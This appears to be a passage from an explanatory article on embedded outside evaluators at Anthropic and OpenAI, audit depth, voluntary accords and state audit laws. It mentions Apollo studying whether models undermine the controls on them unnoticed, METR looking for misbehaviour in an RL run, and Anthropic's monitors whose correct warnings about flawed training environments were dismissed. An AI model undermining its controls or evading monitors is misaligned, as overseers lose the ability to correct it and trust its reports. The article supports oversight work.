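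Anthropic didn't say how many product engineers it had or how many people already worked on security. Adding 150 people would quadruple a security staff of 50 but increase a staff of 1,500 by only 10%. The total effort also depends on how long they stayed. If all 150 stayed for three months, it came to 450 person-months, or 37.5 person-years. Anthropic also moved researchers out of pretraining and RL but didn't say how many.

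The exit conditions are the best part of this arrangement. Engineers couldn't leave just because a set period had ended. Anthropic lists concrete results, such as cutting the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, and an auditor could count those accounts before and after. The public can't tell how demanding the conditions were without seeing them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

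In September, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such *embedded* evaluators could see records that outside testers never get, and outside testers may have only a few weeks with a model. By the end of November, evaluators had begun or agreed to work on quite different terms.

| Outside team | Staff and time | Access | Publication |
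|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (pilot) | One person each, three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Broad summary; no right to disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
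| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Alignment evaluations after training | Findings for OpenAI and the public |

Anthropic's arrangement is the closest to the pledge. METR's staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR may comment publicly on any redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish, while those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

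Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company can't publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead. That access could let METR confirm what resources a project received, but whether METR can trace compute from a budget to a finished project depends on which internal systems it can query. Tracing could also be harder if the access excludes a category such as model architecture, because the number of operations in a training run depends partly on the model's design.

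METR's first report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

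A reader of such a report has to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having only Anthropic's. Redactions might matter less for a compute promise. An evaluator could report that "the company delivered between 90% and 110% of the GPU-hours it promised" while keeping the research findings and every underlying number secret.

OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, are more limited. Apollo Research's team will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

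Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. This rule would matter a great deal when checking whether a company delivered the resources it promised. The first public evidence about the Superalignment team's compute came from staff. Under these terms, an evaluator who heard the same account would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence, such as budget records, before publishing it.

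Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, so it is partly a contractor. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, with access to saved copies of the model and records of its training episodes. If this is the run that OpenAI held back until August, the dates on those copies might show when work stopped and restarted. But none of the four assignments, as OpenAI describes them, is to check a pause or measure how much compute and staff time went to safety.

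Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in an NPR report reproduced by HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

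Staff may also be wary of talking. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. This matters because interviews are among the few ways to learn about a request for chips that a manager refused.

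### The accord and the state laws

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CNBC, it encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". An auditor normally compares a company's claims with evidence, but an evaluator can test a finished model without opening any company records, so a company could satisfy that phrase without anyone looking at its compute budget. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements fulfil those commitments, though he thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

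State law can make outside checks compulsory. Illinois SB 315, for example, provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit works well for a promise such as 20 million GPU-hours by December, because the total can still be checked when the auditor arrives. It is much less suited to an 11-day pause, because unless the company must keep detailed job logs, the auditor may find only a memo ordering the pause and another ending it. A California law concerns a registry of AI auditors. Registration can help a regulator exclude unqualified firms and those with conflicts of interest, but a registered auditor still needs a right to see the logs, question staff and obtain compute records from the cloud provider.

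### How deep an audit goes

An outside "audit" can mean a week of reading policies or a year of inspecting clusters. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, proposed a scale to distinguish between levels of auditing. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

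The assurance scale describes how much confidence a reader can have in an evaluator's conclusions, while Anthropic's three tiers describe what an evaluator may see and publish. An evaluator in the top tier could still give weak assurance about compute if every figure came from a company-controlled dashboard. The OpenAI pilots probably belong near the bottom of the scale, since they are short and OpenAI has a say in what the evaluators examine. METR's access at Anthropic is deeper, but it too relies largely on the company's own records.

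### Audits as paperwork

Critics of audits fear that companies will learn to produce the documents an auditor expects without changing the work itself. Anthropic's own account of its RL environments offers some evidence for this. The company had automated monitors and required people to rule on whatever the monitors flagged, so an auditor who checked only that reviews had taken place would have found no problem. But in some cases the reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

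Companies select their evaluators, which gives an evaluator a reason to avoid findings that would end its invitation. Funding is also a concern, and CNBC quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay for the work. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, in The Indian Express, cites people who told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before.

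Anthropic compares METR's access to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Examiners who stay all year can learn how the business works and notice when a record looks odd. The comparison supports long-term access, but bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic under an agreement with the company.

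Financial auditing offers a more practical reply to the paperwork objection. An auditor who wants to know whether a company has $10 million in the bank asks the bank. An auditor of compute could likewise get usage records directly from the cloud provider, then trace a random sample of the declared safety jobs to the code and the staff who ran them. Nuclear inspectors go further by weighing and sampling material and leaving seals and cameras behind. In both professions, at least some of the evidence comes from a source that the audited organisation doesn't control.

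Checks by either profession can fail. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001, while Enron was also paying it for consulting. The United States responded by restricting such consulting and creating a body to inspect auditors. AI evaluators have no equivalent supervisor yet, but readers can at least check whether a report states who paid for it, which records the evaluator obtained without the company's help, and which requests the company refused.
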